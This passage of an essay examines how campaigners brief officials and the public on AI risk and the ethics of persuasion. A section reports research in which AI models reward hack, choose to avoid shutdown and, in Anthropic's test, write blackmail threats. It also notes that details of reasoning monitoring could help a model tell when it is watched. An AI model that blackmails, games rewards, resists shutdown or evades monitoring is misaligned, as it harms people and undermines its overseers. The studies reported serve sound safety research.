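More evidence doesn't always help. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on public services, and found that they relied more on their existing attitudes when they received more evidence. But evidence did change policy in a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities by Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021). Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers raised the chance that their town used such letters by 10 percentage points. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial,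 and a mayor can order them. A legislator who hears about superintelligence has no equally simple response, so a briefing may work better if it makes a modest request, such as asking the legislator to put a question to a minister.

### Exercises and demonstrations

In a tabletop exercise, officials make decisions in an imagined crisis instead of listening to a talk. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game designed by researchers, teams play governments and AI companies. They choose what to develop and whom to negotiate with, facilitators announce the consequences, and the next round is set further in the future. Drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 games, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) reported that races between teams often made the situation unstable and that the international agreements players reached were hard to maintain. The researchers believe the game taught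 players about these problems, but they didn't compare the players with people who had only read a briefing.

An older exercise, *Dark Winter*, shows how hard it is to trace an exercise's effect on policy. In June 2001, former American officials and others acted out a National Security Council meeting during a smallpox attack. Later that year the government ordered enough vaccine for the whole population, but by then the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters had happened. Critics also objected to the designers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others. A game about AI depends just as much on its designers' assumptions. If they decide that a system will escape in the third round, the players learn how they would respond to an escape, but not how likely one is.

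Live demonstrations let officials see how a real system behaves. According to AESOP Academy (2026), researchers held one for members of the House on 22 April 2026, in which AI models with their safeguards removed readily gave instructions for attacks. Like voice-cloning demonstrations, it illustrated misuse rather than loss of control. Letting officials choose some of the requests could make such a session more convincing, because they would be less likely to suspect a rehearsed trick. Presenters could still keep the dangerous details off the screen.

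### Closed doors in Washington

On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress in private at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had reported beforehand that the physicist Max Tegmark would also speak, as would Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

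The organisers had billed the briefing as bipartisan, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator present, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Nobody gave sworn testimony or kept a transcript. British parliamentarians told García Martínez they were glad that privacy let them ask "silly questions", but it also means that outsiders know only what participants in this briefing chose to tell reporters.

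According to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, Sanders said afterwards that members of Congress felt a growing urgency, and Representative Ted Lieu said that people must control AI and not the other way round. Neither remark shows that the briefing changed anyone's mind, because Sanders had organised it and Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began.

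A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill, which would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The briefing can't have prompted it, because on 8 September *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had already described efforts in both countries to ban superintelligence. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a separate safety bill within a week. Senator Josh Hawley had also already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

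The same caution applies to the briefing of the UN Security Council. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. Two days later, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The announcement followed a summit between the two countries' presidents, which is a more likely explanation than the briefing.

### The national security argument

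Campaigners increasingly present superintelligence to officials as a threat to national security. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this makes governments more willing to restrict companies despite the economic cost, and involves defence ministries and heads of government. Sobel's bill takes the same approach. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security by displacing or neutralising the authorities. Officials can accept that definition without a theory of machine consciousness or an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

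Warning security officials about AI's power can backfire because they are also responsible for keeping ahead of rivals. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. Its members took AI's power seriously and concluded that America should build such a system first. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* accepts that major powers have a clear incentive to seek a military advantage, but argues that they could lose control of their own weapons.

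A warning alone may not change an official's mind. Suppose an official scores outcomes at +10 if their country gets a controllable superintelligence first, −10 if a rival does, and −100 if people lose control of it. Suppose also that the rival will build it regardless, that there is a 10% chance of losing control, and that each side would have an even chance of winning a race.

value of holding back = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19

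value of racing = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10

An official might score losing control of superintelligence at −100, a rival country building it and keeping control at −10, and their own country doing so at 0. If holding back means the rival builds it, and the chance of losing control is 10% whoever does, holding back scores −19 and racing scores −10, so racing looks better. If a briefing convinces the official that the chance is 50%, the scores become −55 and −50, and racing still looks better. The answer changes if racing itself makes losing control more likely. When the chance is 10% without a race, holding back scores better once racing raises it above 19%. An agreement under which neither side builds superintelligence scores 0, which is better than either option.

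A security briefing has to explain how haste could cause a loss of control, and how each country could check that the other was keeping an agreement. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, and proposes agreements between governments along with measures to deter anyone from building it. The proposal would leave other military AI alone, which makes it easier for a defence official to accept. But an official who doubts that inspectors could tell permitted AI from forbidden AI may still prefer to race.

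## When does persuasion about AI risk become dishonest or dangerous?

A campaigner who thinks everyone's life is at stake may be tempted to say whatever works, including dishonest claims. Even a true statement about AI could do harm, for instance by helping an attacker.

### Manipulation, framing and emotion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups: those that say it bypasses or undermines people's reasoning, those that say it tricks them into a mistake, and those that say it puts pressure on them, as nagging and guilt trips do. No theory covers every case that people call manipulation.

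The trickery theory is the most useful for judging warnings about AI. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to give someone false beliefs, focus their attention on things less relevant to the decision, or stir emotions that don't suit the situation. Noggle judges this by the speaker's own view of what is true and fitting, so a speaker who sincerely overestimates the danger is mistaken but not manipulative.

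By this standard, frightening people isn't manipulative in itself. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body don't seem manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. A description of AI catastrophe becomes manipulative if the speaker wants listeners to be more afraid than the speaker thinks the danger warrants. Likewise, every speaker emphasizes some facts and leaves others out, and this becomes manipulative if the speaker expects it to mislead.

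Framing is harder to judge, because a speaker has to choose some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing the most effective wording can still be manipulative, which some people deny. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. A speaker who has to state a probability can avoid the problem by giving both the chance of disaster and the chance of escaping it.

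Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, the lives saved seem to justify the trick. Someone who expects extinction could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything. But the interrogator knows there is a bomb and is deceiving the person who planted it, whereas a campaigner is unsure about the danger and would be deceiving the people at risk, some of whom might otherwise have spotted a mistake in the argument.

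### Four hard cases

Suppose a campaigner fears extinction but speaks only about jobs and children, because the Seismic Foundation's research suggests those themes work better. She can defend this by saying that these harms are real and that people often support the same law for different reasons. But a parent who joins her group to protect children from chatbots may find that his donation is spent campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The political theorist Keith Dowding thinks democratic persuaders shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. The campaigner is manipulating her audience if she privately thinks the law would do little for jobs or children, but she is only choosing what to emphasise if she would support it for the children's sake alone and tells anyone who asks that she also fears extinction.

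A speaker who says the risk of AI catastrophe is 50% while believing it is 10% is lying. The best excuse is that many people treat 10% as negligible, so the false number might bring their concern closer to what he thinks the risk warrants. But a listener who would support a pause in AI development only if the risk were above 20% would oppose it at 10% and support it at 50%. The speaker has made her decision for her, without giving her a reason he believes. He could instead have told her 10% and argued that this is far too high.

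Another speaker describes Anthropic's blackmail test without mentioning that researchers had invented the executive. Many listeners will wrongly believe there was a real victim, even though it is true that the model wrote the threat. A short account has to leave out most of the details, but an honest one includes any condition that would change what a reasonable listener concludes. This usually takes only a few words. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opens by calling the company, the executive and his affair fictional, and the story is still gripping.

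The last case is a vivid story that a campaigner chooses because it spreads. Reach is a good reason to prefer one accurate story to another, since a story informs only the people it reaches. But choosing a story for its reach can be manipulative by the standard of the philosopher Michael Klenk, who thinks manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method shows people good reasons. That description fits a campaigner who would have picked the same story even if it were misleading, but not one who first rules out the misleading stories and then picks the most popular of the rest.

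### What do false alarms cost?

An honest warning can also damage trust if the danger doesn't arrive. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough to study. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed 12–29% more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people stop responding to warnings that often prove wrong.

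Other studies found weaker effects. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders and then struck further north. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) gave people advice about frost and asked them to decide whether to salt roads. People followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, though small differences in the false-alarm rate didn't matter. Telling them the probability of frost made them follow the advice more and make better decisions.

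That last result is useful for warnings about AI, because even an accurate warning will probably look like a false alarm. If the chance of extinction in the next ten years is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity will survive the decade and the forecast will seem wrong. It will also seem wrong if precautions work. A speaker who gave the probability at the start can at least point out that survival was always the more likely outcome.

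Critics already use old forecasts against new warnings. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still cite the episode as proof that AI companies exaggerate. Critics of Geoffrey Hinton bring up his 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. That forecast was about jobs, but it is fair evidence of how well he judges timing.

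Critics also treat changes in a forecast as defeats. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company's AI had raced far ahead of the others. When the *AI 2027* team gave later dates that November, sceptics saw this as a retreat. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, but an audience that remembers only the year in a title will hear each change as an admission of error. As with advice on masks during COVID-19, it helps to say in advance what would change the estimate.

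### Information that does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom described ways in which spreading true information can cause harm. Three of his types matter most here:

- **Data hazard:** a specific detail helps someone do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that a certain kind of weapon is possible.
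- **Attention hazard:** pointing to something makes it more dangerous, even though the information is already public.

Data hazards are the easiest to avoid, since a general audience rarely needs the details. Voters can understand that AI might help a terrorist make a biological weapon without learning which germ to use or what steps to follow. Officials who design safeguards may need to know more, but they can learn it in private.

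Attention hazards are harder to avoid, because a warning has to draw attention to something. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Warnings about AI may also have encouraged people to build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, had got many people interested in building human-level AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and other companies might have built similar systems anyway.

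By 2026, governments and companies largely knew that AI is powerful without campaigners telling them. The remaining risk in warning them lies more in how a speaker describes the danger. Saying "whoever builds this first will rule the world" is more likely to encourage a race than saying "nobody knows how to control this."

### Can text about hostile AI make AI hostile?

AI models learn from text that includes articles and stories about AI that deceives people. Some researchers worry that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave by training on such text. Bostrom's list includes a similar hazard for people, who can pick up bad behaviour from bad role models.

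In an early test at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats on tasks to get a higher score. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, reported that these documents could make cheating more or less common without demonstrating it, though the researchers called the results preliminary. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, concluded that publishing descriptions of how AI might do harm could make AI more likely to do it.

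In a more thorough experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only what the training text said about AI. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered one safe and one harmful action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The researchers wrote the documents they added to the training text to match some of these questions, and held back the rest to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

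| Training text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and reports of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and reports of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added text about bad AI had a small effect that didn't carry over to the other questions. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on this text even made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added such text only near the end of the initial training, the increase in harmful choices remained after the further training.

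These models were far less capable than current ones, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do. Removing text about AI did reduce harmful choices, but the researchers had removed almost everything about AI, along with text about fictional villains, so nobody can tell how much the warnings contributed. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text, or roughly four million 1,000-word articles, so a single essay or campaign is unlikely to have a measurable effect.

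Text about AI behaving well made a much bigger difference. Many of these documents still dealt with danger, by describing an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut its rate of blackmail in tests from 65% to 19%.

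Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The Next Web claimed in a headline that Claude had learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI. The experiment showed that good stories help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. Conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas helped at least as much, and they contained no evil AI to cancel out.

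The effects of such documents may also be easy to undo. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to put a set of rules above profit when choosing ships for a trade route. The model followed the rules 90% of the time. When 2% of the examples in its later training favoured profit, it followed them only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed them when asked. The experiment didn't involve text about hostile AI. If such text works the same way, developers could probably override its effects with a few good examples, but a few bad examples could override good influences just as easily.

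None of this is a strong reason to stop warning the public. Developers can filter harmful text out of training data or add better examples much more easily than campaigners can keep an argument secret. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the argument. The case is stronger for withholding technical details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which Tice and colleagues note could help a model work out when someone is watching.

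### Letting AI do the persuading

A campaign can now have an AI system argue its case to thousands of people at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that were trying to persuade them. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

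The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with it, compared with 78% with other instructions. But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign might therefore be able to remove the errors without losing the persuasive effect.

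*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and could win £1,000. In text conversations, AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. AI also beat professional fundraisers at persuading participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p and the fundraisers raised it by 7p.

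AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

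Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants couldn't tell which kind they were talking to.

Campaigners could defend this use of AI by pointing out that it lets a small charity answer each person's questions, which a leaflet can't do. If the answers are accurate, people may end up better informed. Their opponents will probably use AI too, and may have more money to spend on it.

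A campaign that tunes a system to change minds without checking whether its claims are true is negligent in Klenk's sense. Accuracy may not be enough either, since someone who receives dozens of claims in a few minutes can't weigh them all. Using such a system to warn about AI would also demonstrate, on a small scale, one of the dangers the campaign warns about, which is that AI could come to influence people in ways they can't resist or check.

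A system would be easier to defend if people chose to consult it and it told them who runs it and what those people want. Someone would check its claims in advance, and it would give the best objections to its own case and keep its answers short enough for people to think about each point. Such a system would probably persuade no better than a practised debater, so a campaign would gain mainly by talking to more people.
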